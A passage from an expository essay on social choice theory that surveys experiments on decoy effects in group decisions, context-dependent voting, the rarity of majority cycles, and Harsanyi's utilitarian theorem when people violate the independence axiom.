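| *C*, with a poor interview | 580 | 35 |

Each group had four members and saw one version of *C*. Two members received only the English scores and preferred *A*, while the other two received only the interview scores and preferred *B*. All four ranked *C* last.

When *C* has poor English, the widest gap in the English scores is between *B* and *C*, so the members who saw those scores should accept both *A* and *B*. The members who saw the interview scores should accept only *B*, so *B* is the only applicant acceptable to everybody. When *C* has a poor interview, the same reasoning favours *A*.

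A second experiment used groups of three in which two members preferred *B* from the start. The table shows how many groups chose *B* after discussing the applicants and agreeing unanimously.

| Groups | *C* has poor English | *C* has a poor interview |
|---|---|---|
| Four members, evenly divided | 19 of 22 | 9 of 22 |
| Three members, two of whom prefer *B* | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

All the other groups in the table chose *A*. Although the samples were small, both shifts were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The members' initial rankings were the same with both versions of *C*, so any rule that uses only rankings, including the Borda count, would have given the same result both times. The groups must have responded to something besides the rankings, most likely the strength of members' preferences.

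Discussion complicates this, because members could tell each other the scores they had seen. By the end, only 15 per cent of members in the four-person groups and 12 per cent in the three-person groups still preferred an applicant the group had not chosen. *C* may have affected how the groups combined their members' opinions, or it may have changed the opinions themselves.

Ohtsubo and Miller checked how individuals choose when they see every score. With the scores from the second experiment, 10 of 22 people chose *A* when *C* had poor English, and 9 of 23 did when *C* had a poor interview. Pooling the information therefore doesn't seem to produce the reversal by itself. But they had also tried another set of scores and dropped it because people's choices seemed to shift with *C*. The check therefore shows only that individuals' choices are stable for some sets of scores.

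A chair who wanted *A* or *B* could exploit the effect by removing, before the meeting, an applicant who had no chance, and could plausibly explain that nobody wants that person. Ohtsubo and Miller doubt that this would be easy, since the chair would need to know how strongly each member feels, and people may hold steadier views on questions that matter to them. The result is only suggestive for large elections, because millions of voters do not talk until they agree. Only the first part of the mechanism, in which each person decides which options are acceptable, could carry over to an approval ballot.

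### Grades in words

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki address this worry in their case for majority judgment, a rule under which each voter grades every candidate in words such as "excellent", "good" or "poor", and the candidate with the best median grade wins. They argue that people know what these words mean before they see the list of candidates, so a voter should be able to call someone good without comparing them with anybody. They would also word the instructions so that voters think of themselves as judging each candidate separately.

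To test this, researchers could give two groups of voters ballots that differ by one candidate and compare the grades they give the other candidates. Ohtsubo and Miller's ratings are a rough substitute. Their scale ran from 0 to 100, with verbal labels only at its ends, "very undesirable" and "very desirable".

| Who gave the ratings | Applicant | *C* has poor English | *C* has a poor interview |
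|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who saw every score | *A* | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| | *B* | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Groups of four, after choosing | *A* | 77.1 | 81.9 |
| | *B* | 88.7 | 79.1 |

The individuals' ratings hardly moved, as Balinski and Laraki would expect. But they rated the two versions of *C* about equally, at 51 and 49, so neither version gave them much reason to adjust their standards. The groups' ratings did move, but the groups had just agreed on a winner and may have raised its rating to match. Neither result shows whether ratings in words are more stable than ratings in numbers. A shared vocabulary also wouldn't stop a voter from grading tactically, for example by calling a decent rival "poor".

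### Decoys among policies and verdicts

*Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997), by the political scientist Kaisa Herne, studies the attraction and compromise effects in politics. To address the objection that earlier studies had relied on hypothetical choices, Herne (1999) repeated the test with gambles for real money, and the decoy effects persisted. This answers the objection for gambles more than for policies, because an experimenter can pay out a gamble but cannot enact a tax.

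In their 2014 reply to Frederick's group, Huber, Payne and Puto also cited work on hiring and legal judgement. Scott Highhouse reported in 1996 that decoy applicants can affect which of two other applicants people prefer. That year, Mark Kelman, Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky found both the compromise effect and the attraction effect among people deciding legal cases.

These tasks resemble the work of a hiring committee or a jury, whose members learn about the options from a short written or spoken account, often have no prior preference, and choose from a list that somebody else drew up. Whoever draws up the list of possible verdicts may therefore influence the verdict.

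Many voters in a national election already support a party, and they disagree about which issues matter. Huber and his colleagues listed both as conditions that weaken the attraction effect. Voters also see and hear the candidates, and Frederick and colleagues found that the effect typically disappears when people perceive even one attribute directly. A referendum between two unfamiliar spending plans, described by their costs and benefits, would be closer to the laboratory experiments.

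In *Incentivized choice in large-scale voting experiments*, Artiga Gonzalez, Granic and colleagues (2024) gave votes real consequences by donating money to the winning party's campaign. They ran the vote online among 1,240 people who were representative of the Dutch population. Like earlier studies with hypothetical votes, they found that approval voting concentrates more votes on smaller parties. They compared voting rules, so the result doesn't show whether an extra party changes how people judge the rest. The same method could test this if half of the participants saw a ballot with one party missing.

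### Judging one candidate against another

In *Context-dependent Voting*, Callander and Wilson (2006) analysed data gathered during the 1996 US congressional election and found that context had a significant effect on voting.

Their theory places voters and candidates on a line from left to right. In the standard theory, a voter's opinion of a candidate depends only on the distance between them. Callander and Wilson add a comparison with the rival, so that the utility of voting for candidate *L* when the rival is *R* is

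u(*L*) = α d(*L*) + δ c(*L*, *R*).

Here d(*L*) is higher the closer *L* is to the voter, c(*L*, *R*) is positive if *L* is closer than *R* and negative if *L* is further away, and α and δ are the weights on the two parts. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, give an example of a formula for the comparison:

c(*L*, *R*) = *R*'s distance / (*L*'s distance + *R*'s distance) − ½.

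If *L* is 1 unit from the voter and *R* is 2 units away, *L* gets 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.17. If *R* moves out to 4 units, *L* gets 4/5 − 1/2 = 0.30, so the voter likes *L* more, even though *L* hasn't moved.

When both candidates have clear platforms, this can't make a voter switch sides, because the closer candidate is ahead on both parts of the formula. It can still matter because every voter has a third option, staying at home. A lukewarm supporter of *L* may turn out once *R* becomes more extreme. Callander and Wilson report that context affects turnout in their data.

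However, the same supporter may turn out simply because they have more to lose from *R* winning when *R* is further away. People who vote because of these stakes can have fixed rankings of the candidates. A single election offers no comparison in which the rival changes but the stakes stay the same, so the 1996 data are better evidence that rivals affect turnout than that voters violate menu independence.

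Vague promises are the other case in which context can change a vote. Suppose *L* promises a policy 1 unit from the voter's ideal, while *R* is equally likely to deliver the ideal policy or one that is 2 units away. Let d be minus the squared distance. A voter who looks only at distance prefers *L*, by −1 to an average of −2. The comparison favours *R*, who gets 1/2 in the good case and 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 in the bad one. The average is 1/6, which leaves *L* with −1/6. With α = 1 and δ = 4,

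u(*L*) = −1 − 4/6 = −1.67

u(*R*) = −2 + 4/6 = −1.33,

and the voter chooses the vague candidate.

Callander and Wilson prove that if context matters enough to voters, candidates will compete by being vague, and voters end up worse off than if the law required clear platforms. Their 2006 model has an equilibrium in which only two candidates run, on different platforms, and deter anyone else from entering. This fits Duverger's law, the tendency of single-winner elections to produce two main parties. These are results about models, and politicians may be vague or stay out of a race for reasons unrelated to how voters compare candidates.

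### How often majorities cycle

Experimenters choose options that are likely to cause trouble. Michel Regenwetter, Bernard Grofman and their collaborators instead asked how often trouble occurs in the preferences of real electorates. They looked for majority cycles, in which majority rule fails to rank the candidates. *Behavioural social choice* recounts that theorists had long expected cycles to be common, but survey and ballot data contained virtually none.

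Much of the theorists' pessimism came from assuming an *impartial culture*, in which every possible ranking of the candidates is equally common in the population. Every pair of candidates is then tied in the population, and chance alone decides which of them wins a majority among the people who vote. Even a slight lean in the population removes most of this randomness. If 51 per cent of a large population prefer *A* to *B*, and 20,000 randomly chosen members vote, *B* will win a majority only about once in 400 elections.

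Regenwetter and colleagues examined eight presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, from 1998 to 2005. Each had five candidates and roughly 20,000 voters or more, who could rank as many candidates as they wished. They analysed the ballots in two ways, one assuming that voters like unranked candidates less than every candidate they ranked, and the other assuming nothing about how voters compare unranked candidates with any others. They then drew 10,000 random samples from each set of ballots to see how easily small changes in who voted, or in how officials counted, could alter the result.

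None of the eight elections had a majority cycle, with close to 100 per cent confidence under both assumptions. In six of them, majority rule, the Borda count and a count of first places also chose the same winner in more than 99 per cent of the samples. Under an impartial culture, the three methods would agree less than half the time. The clearest exception was the 2005 election, in which they agreed in 2 per cent of the samples under the first assumption and 63 per cent under the second.

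This is good evidence that the conflict central to Arrow's theorem is rare in elections like these. If there is no cycle and voters' rankings stay fixed, majority rule will keep the same winner when a loser withdraws. But the ballots don't show whether the rankings stay fixed. Each voter ranked one list of candidates once, and a ranked ballot can't record a circular preference or one that would change with a different list. The voters also belonged to a single profession, though Regenwetter and colleagues describe them as fairly politicised.

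Discussion may be one reason cycles are rare. According to *Deliberative Democracy and Incompatibilities of Choice Norms*, people who deliberate together tend to end up with preferences that fit Black's condition, which rules out cycles. But Ohtsubo and Miller's groups show that discussion can also make a choice depend on an applicant nobody wants, so it may remove cycles while adding another kind of instability.

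Regenwetter and colleagues also warn about the common practice of reporting only what most participants chose. They imagine three people choosing between pairs of gambles, each following prospect theory with different decision weights and values. One ranks the gambles *A*, *B*, *C*, another *B*, *C*, *A*, and the third *C*, *A*, *B*. The majority choices form a cycle, which prospect theory cannot explain for a single person. A rival theory, the priority heuristic, correctly predicts all three majority choices, although none of the three people follows it. Ballot experiments have the same weakness if researchers report only the winner from each list of candidates.

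## Utilitarian aggregation when people violate the independence axiom

Voting rules use rankings or marks for candidates. Utilitarians want to add up how much each policy benefits each person, and since most policies have uncertain results, they have to evaluate lotteries. They usually justify the addition with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Peitler and Schlag also relied on. The theorem assumes that everyone obeys the independence axiom, so the experiments on lotteries are directly relevant to it.

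### Harsanyi's theorem

The lotteries in the theorem have results for the whole group, such as "Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry". Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out three assumptions:

- Each individual's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- Society's preferences over them satisfy the same axioms.
- Society respects unanimous preferences, even if some people are indifferent. This is Peitler and Schlag's strong Pareto condition.

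Let *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ be expected utilities that represent the individuals' preferences, and let *W* be one that represents society's. Then there are positive weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that, for every lottery *p*,

*W*(*p*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*p*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*p*) + *b*.

The assumptions don't determine how large the weights are. Peitler and Schlag's two rules are proposals for setting them.

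Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the result for a case with two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each and a coconut 0. Suppose that Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.8. Suppose also that, on society's scale, a coconut each is worth 0, a banana each is worth 1, and a banana for one and a coconut for the other is worth 0.5, whoever gets the banana. How much is an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob worth?

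First, suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. He is indifferent to what Ann gets, so society must agree with Ann that her apple is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana. A banana for Ann alone is worth 0.5, so an apple for Ann alone is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob alone is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

Next, compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple in both, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry in both. If each cares only about their own fruit, they are both indifferent, and so is society. Let *x* be the value of the apple and the strawberry together. Then

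½*x* + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.40,

so *x* = 0.70, the sum of the two separate values.

The argument depends mostly on society's independence axiom. Each calculation replaces one result inside a lottery with another lottery that society finds equally good. By the indifference version of the axiom, the whole lottery remains as good as before. The individuals' axioms ensure that a single number for each fruit accounts for all of a person's choices between lotteries.

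The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism, because these utilities describe choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 units and another with none have a total of 3.16. A utilitarian would call the two situations equally good. The theorem yields utilitarianism only if utility rises in proportion to well-being, which implies that a fair gamble between doubling one's well-being and losing it all is just as good as keeping what one has. Few people would accept that gamble. The theorem still links society's attitude toward inequality with the attitude toward risk in each person's utilities, but people who violate the independence axiom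 have no such utilities.

### When everybody makes the popular choices

Suppose a group must choose one lottery for all its members. In the first choice, everybody gets either 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, decided by a single draw for the whole group. In the second, a single draw gives everybody either a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky offered individuals these choices in 1979, most preferred the certain 3,000 in the first, and most preferred the chance of 4,000 in the second. If all the members of the group have these preferences, a group that respects unanimous preferences must have them too, and so it also violates the independence axiom.

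A planner who follows the axiom has to overrule everybody at least once, because the axiom requires choosing the smaller prize both times, choosing the larger prize both times, or being indifferent both times.

Real groups are rarely unanimous, but one person's violations of the axiom are enough to make society's preferences violate it. When choices affect only Ann, everybody else is indifferent, so society must follow her preferences, even if they violate the axiom.

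Society must therefore overrule unanimous preferences, give up the axiom, or stop claiming to aggregate the preferences that people actually have.

### Overruling a unanimous choice

Economists already have a reason to distrust some unanimous choices. Mongin and Pivato describe two people considering a project whose result depends on which of two events happens.

| | First event | Second event |
|---|---|---|
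| *A*'s probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| *B*'s probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *A*'s utility from the project | 20 | −10 |
| *B*'s utility from the project | −10 | 20 |

Each expects a utility of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, against 0 without the project, so both support it. But they agree only because their disagreement about the probabilities offsets their disagreement about what would be good. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, and it is a fair reason to discount their unanimous support. That reason doesn't apply to the group choosing between 3,000 and 4,000, whose members all know the odds and prefer the same prize for the same reason.

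The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a narrower requirement, that society must respect unanimous preferences when no option involves risk or when everybody is certain to end up as well off as everybody else. This lets a planner overrule people when a gamble they all like would leave some of them far worse off than others. But when one draw gives everybody the same prize, they all end up equally well off, so society must still violate independence as its members do. A planner could then overrule them only on the grounds that they are all making the same mistake.

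### Correcting the preferences first

Harsanyi knew in 1955 that people's choices between lotteries don't always fit the axioms. He suggested using the preferences they would show if they had perfect information and reasoned logically and carefully. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following the philosopher John Broome, leave out preferences and read the theorem as a claim about which lotteries are *better for* people. The choices of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents are then no objection to the theorem, since people can choose something that is worse for them.

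Correcting preferences makes the most sense when violations come from how lotteries are described. In the experiment by Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, most violations disappeared in the clearer format. A planner could reasonably rely on the choices people made in that format.

Herweg and colleagues found that some people stand by their violations of the independence axiom. A planner who "corrects" these people's preferences is using ones they have considered and rejected. If the theorem is read as a claim about what is good for people, evidence of these violations doesn't count against it, but somebody then has to argue that what is good for a person obeys the axiom. Gustafsson's coin toss is one such argument, though a person who sticks to a plan can resist it.

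### Letting society violate the axiom

If people stand by their choices and all bear the same risk, giving up the axiom for society seems the smallest sacrifice. Gustafsson's argument applies to such a society, which would pay a dollar after the coin lands even though, before the toss, it preferred not to pay. But each member would also pay that dollar when choosing for themselves.

Some economists think society should violate the axiom even when all its members obey it. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to Harsanyi's theorem with an example in which two people, here called Ann and Bob, both want something that only one can have.

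| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for it | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |

With equal weights, the sum of expected utilities is 1 in both rows, so Harsanyi's society is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". His preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that if it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the item, replacing Ann with Bob when the coin lands tails should make no difference.

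Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality, because social choices should meet the same standards of rationality as personal ones. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since Diamond's example tests whether the independence axiom belongs among those standards.

Harsanyi's other reply is that Ann and Bob have already been through a lottery, which decided who would be Ann and who would be Bob. In another of his theorems, he asks what a rational observer would want if they had an equal chance of being each member of society, with that member's tastes. This observer has a 50% chance of getting the thing with or without a coin toss, and so has no reason to prefer the toss. Simon Grant and colleagues (2010) object to treating the two kinds of lottery alike, arguing that preferences about the chance of being Ann need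 not follow the same axioms as preferences about Ann's chance of winning.

When people violate the independence axiom, Harsanyi's observer can also overrule the only person affected by a choice. Suppose that Ann can have 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and that three other people get nothing either way. Ann prefers the 3,000 and nobody else is affected, so society should choose it. But an observer who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. If the observer has the typical preferences, they choose the 4,000. This conflict cannot arise if people obey the axiom.

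Diamond's preference has a price too. However the coin lands, exactly one person gets the thing, and society doesn't care which. Anyone who prefers the toss must therefore reject a principle weaker than the axiom, that two options are equally good if their results are equally good whatever happens. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal accepted this in 1992 and allowed society to multiply people's expected utilities as well as add them. In a simple case of their rule, *W* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *U*₁*U*₂, giving the thing to Ann is worth 1 and the toss is worth

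½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25.

But once the coin lands heads, giving Ann the item is worth 1 again, while another toss is worth 1.25, so a planner who considers only future outcomes will keep tossing. The planner can stop by taking into account the chance Bob has already had, which is a form of the resolute choice McClennen defended.

Concern for fair chances can also conflict with concern for fair results. In an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one policy gives one person a utility of 3 and another a utility of 1 for certain. Under a second policy, a coin toss decides which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 2, but it always leaves them more unequal than the first policy does.

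A planner may also be unable to say how much of one person's gain makes up for another's loss. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) describes a consumer who has no view on whether to give up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. The consumer prefers neither trade to keeping what they have, although a coin toss between the trades would bring an average gain of one apple and one orange. Lederman thinks it implausible to prefer a lottery to what one has when one prefers none of its possible results. He proves that, under some further assumptions, this principle conflicts with the independence axiom, and he builds a theory that drops the axiom. If we replace the apples and oranges with Ann's and Bob's gains, the principle also conflicts with unanimity, because Ann and Bob would both want the toss if they each maximise their average gain.

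### People in the planner's position

Schneider and Leland (2019), in *Salience and Social Choice*, tested whether people obey conditions like these when they divide money among others. They ran the experiment with 100 students in sessions of 20. Each student made ten choices between ways of paying ten people on the other side of the room, so nobody could receive money from their own choice. One student's choice on each side took effect. Two pairs of questions copied the structure of the lottery experiments, with numbers of people in place of probabilities.

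| Question | More equal option | Option with the larger total |
|---|---|---|
| Common consequence, first | $3 to each of ten people | $5 to five people, $3 to four, nothing to one |
| Common consequence, second | $3 to six people, nothing to four | $5 to five people, nothing to five |
| Common ratio, first | $2 to each of ten people | $5 to five people, nothing to five |
| Common ratio, second | $2 to two people, nothing to eight | $5 to one person, nothing to nine |

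Let *w*($) be the value a planner places on one person receiving a given sum, and suppose that the planner adds up these values. In both common-consequence questions, the planner prefers the more equal option if

6*w*(3) > 5*w*(5) + *w*(0).

The planner should therefore choose the more equal option both times or neither time, however much they dislike inequality. The same is true of the common-ratio questions.

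Many students instead chose equality in the first question of a pair and the larger total in the second. Schneider and Leland tested five properties and found systematic violations of four. For each of the four, between 39 and 56 students reversed their choice in the predicted direction, and between 5 and 9 in the other. In the third violation, students responded to a different description of the same payments. In the fourth, they preferred distributions in which a few people get much more than the rest to those in which a few get much less. That preference contradicts a simple sum of the money, but some rules that add up values and favour the worse off also produce it. The students' choices did not shift systematically when the researchers multiplied every payment by the same factor.

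Schneider and Leland explain the reversals by supposing that people give extra weight to differences that stand out, such as one person in ten getting nothing. Their model, with no adjustable parameters, predicted 70.5 per cent of the choices in the four tests with violations. A standard rule with inequality aversion fitted separately to each student predicted 64.75 per cent.

The students may also have produced the common-ratio pattern by choosing what they thought the recipients would want. Numbered slips decided which recipient got which payment, so each recipient faced a lottery. In the first common-ratio question, the options gave each recipient either $2 for certain or a half chance of $5. In the second, they gave each recipient either a 20 per cent chance of $2 or a 10 per cent chance of $5. The experiment therefore shows that planners violate these conditions, but not whether they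 do so because of their own view of inequality or on the recipients' behalf. As Schneider and Leland acknowledge, neither motive determines what a planner ought to do.

### Adding up preferences that violate the axiom

A planner who gives up expected utility still needs a way to combine people's preferences. In *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin (2004) looked for rules that respect unanimity both before and after uncertainty is resolved. When everyone agrees on the probabilities, such rules exist for expected utility and for some versions of prospect theory.

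A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose that Ann and Bob both follow Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 formula with the same decision weights π, and that a lottery has the result *x* with probability *p* and *y* with probability *q*. Adding their two values gives

π(*p*)[v₁(*x*) + v₂(*x*)] + π(*q*)[v₁(*y*) + v₂(*y*)].

Society then uses the same decision weights as its members, but applies them to the sum of the members' values instead of one person's value. It respects unanimity and violates the axiom exactly as its members do.

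The method depends on people giving the same weight to each probability. Suppose Ann gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.2 and Bob gives it 0.1. One lottery offers a 10 per cent chance that Ann gains 10, and another offers a 10 per cent chance that Bob gains 11. Adding the weighted values favours Ann's lottery, by 2 to 1.1, although society would prefer Bob gaining 11 to Ann gaining 10. McGranaghan and colleagues found that people differ in how they value lotteries, so shared weights are unlikely in practice. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2016) also assumes some uniformity, since its theorems for lotteries use a single ranking for comparisons within one person's life and between different people.

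Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, ask when Arrow's conditions can hold for lotteries. If everybody maximises expected utility, a rule that treats people equally can meet the conditions only when each person divides the options into two classes, good and bad. The rule is then approval voting. If both the independence axiom and transitivity are dropped, people can rank the options in any way, and exactly one rule treats them equally and meets the conditions. To compare two lotteries under this rule, draw a result from each and pick a member of the group at random. Society prefers the lottery whose result that member is more likely to prefer.

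In their example, 100 delegates rank four budget proposals. *A* beats *B* by 70 to 30, *B* beats *C* by 55 to 45, and *C* beats *A* by 55 to 45. *D* loses to both *A* and *C* by 90 to 10. The rule selects a blend of one sixth *A*, one sixth *B* and two thirds *C*. Against *A*, the *C* part of the blend wins by ⅔ × 10 = 6.7 votes and the *B* part loses by ⅙ × 40 = 6.7, so the blend ties. It also ties with *B* and *C*, and it beats *D*. Withdrawing *D* does not change the choice.

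This escape from Arrow's theorem works only for people who always prefer the lottery that is more likely to give the better result. An 80 per cent chance of 4,000 beats a certain 3,000 four times out of five, so these people would take the gamble, but most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took the 3,000. Brandl and Brandt cite experimental support for such preferences, but these preferences do not produce the common-ratio effect. People who have them also ignore how much better one result is than another, which is the information a utilitarian wants most. The rule always finds a best lottery, but it does not always rank the others, because society's preferences can form cycles.

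Aggregation is even harder when nobody knows the probabilities. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, allows for a wide range of attitudes to unknown probabilities. He assumes that society respects unanimity, and that it prefers one option to another if the first has a better result whatever happens. He proves that, if people's tastes are varied enough, both requirements can hold only when everybody maximises expected utility with the same probabilities. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, had reached a similar result for cautious people who consider several sets of probabilities possible and judge each option by the worst of them. Aggregation fails for such people even if they all consider the same sets of probabilities.

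The people in Zuber's theorem obey the independence axiom when they know the probabilities, so the theorem is not about the common-ratio effect. It shows that Harsanyi's way of combining preferences also fails for people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Zuber lists several ways to avoid this result, including weaker forms of unanimity and social preferences that depend on which event happens, but he notes that such social preferences do not help when people depart from expected utility. Weaker forms of unanimity look more promising to him, but they usually lead back to a weighted sum of utilities, which does not answer Diamond's objection about fairness.
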